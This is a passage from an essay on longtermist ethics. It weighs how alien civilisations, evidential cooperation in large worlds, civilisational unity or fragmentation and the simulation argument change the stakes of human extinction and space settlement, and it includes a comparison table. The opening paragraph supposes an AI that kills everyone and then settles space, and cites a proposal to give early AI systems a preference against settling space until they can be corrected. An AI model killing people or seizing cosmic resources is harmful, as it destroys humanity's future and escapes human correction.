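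This ranking makes the cause of extinction important. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the stars available to others, whereas an AI that killed everyone and then settled space would take those stars and keep others out. Riché therefore suggests that, besides trying to give AI the right goals, developers might give early systems a preference against settling space and remove it once they can reliably correct those systems.

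Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* reaches a more modest conclusion than Riché does, calling the case for worrying less about extinction minor. ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, is the idea that we should help people with other values because doing so is evidence that similar people elsewhere will help ours. Finnveden estimates that about a third of the space humans could reach first would stay empty without us, and doubts that ECL justifies caring more than half as much about random aliens' values as about our own. With *r* at two-thirds and *v* at no more than a half, the formula gives a loss of at least two-thirds.

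### How unity changes both conclusions

All these comparisons assume that humanity and aliens would each carry out one set of values. Tomasik comes closest to questioning this. His colleague Simon Knutsson had suggested that any species able to settle space must have learned to cooperate, and so might be more moral than we are. Tomasik replied that such a species might cooperate because of authoritarian rule, or because of loyalty to its own group that didn't extend to outsiders. Since either could unify a species without making it kind, unity is poor evidence of kindness.

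Fragmentation, on the other hand, could make human and alien futures more alike, because colonists racing for the stars might have to live in much the same way whatever their origins. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's preference for humans assumes that our descendants will be able to shape the world as they wish. That is more plausible if a common authority, or easily defended borders, protects them from having to compete. The table shows how both arguments change if the other civilisations are united or divided, and like or unlike us:

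| Other civilisations | Would anyone run ancestor-simulations? | Would it matter if they settled space instead of us? |
|---|---|---|
| Unified and human-like | Probably, unless nearly all of them enforce a ban | Perhaps little, if their governments preserve values like ours |
| Unified and unlike us | Only if some have a use for them | Potentially a great deal, for better or worse |
| Fragmented and human-like | Almost certainly, since a few enthusiasts are enough | Perhaps little, since competition could affect them as it would affect us |
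| Fragmented and unlike us | Quite possibly, if one faction in many has a use for them | It depends on which factions win, and whether competition has made them resemble ours |

The two arguments also constrain each other. If almost every civilisation dies out before it becomes posthuman, there may be few others to claim the space we leave unclaimed. If nearly all survive but lose interest in ancestor-simulations because their values converge, Riché's second hypothesis becomes more plausible, provided human values would converge with theirs.

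If we are in a simulation, distant galaxies may not be simulated in detail, because the simulators would need to show only what we can observe. *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* points out that if most copies of us live in simulations that end fairly soon, the far future matters less than it seems to, while any help we give people now is repeated by every copy. It argues that even a small chance of this greatly raises the relative importance of helping people in the short term, though it doesn't prove that short-term help matters more.
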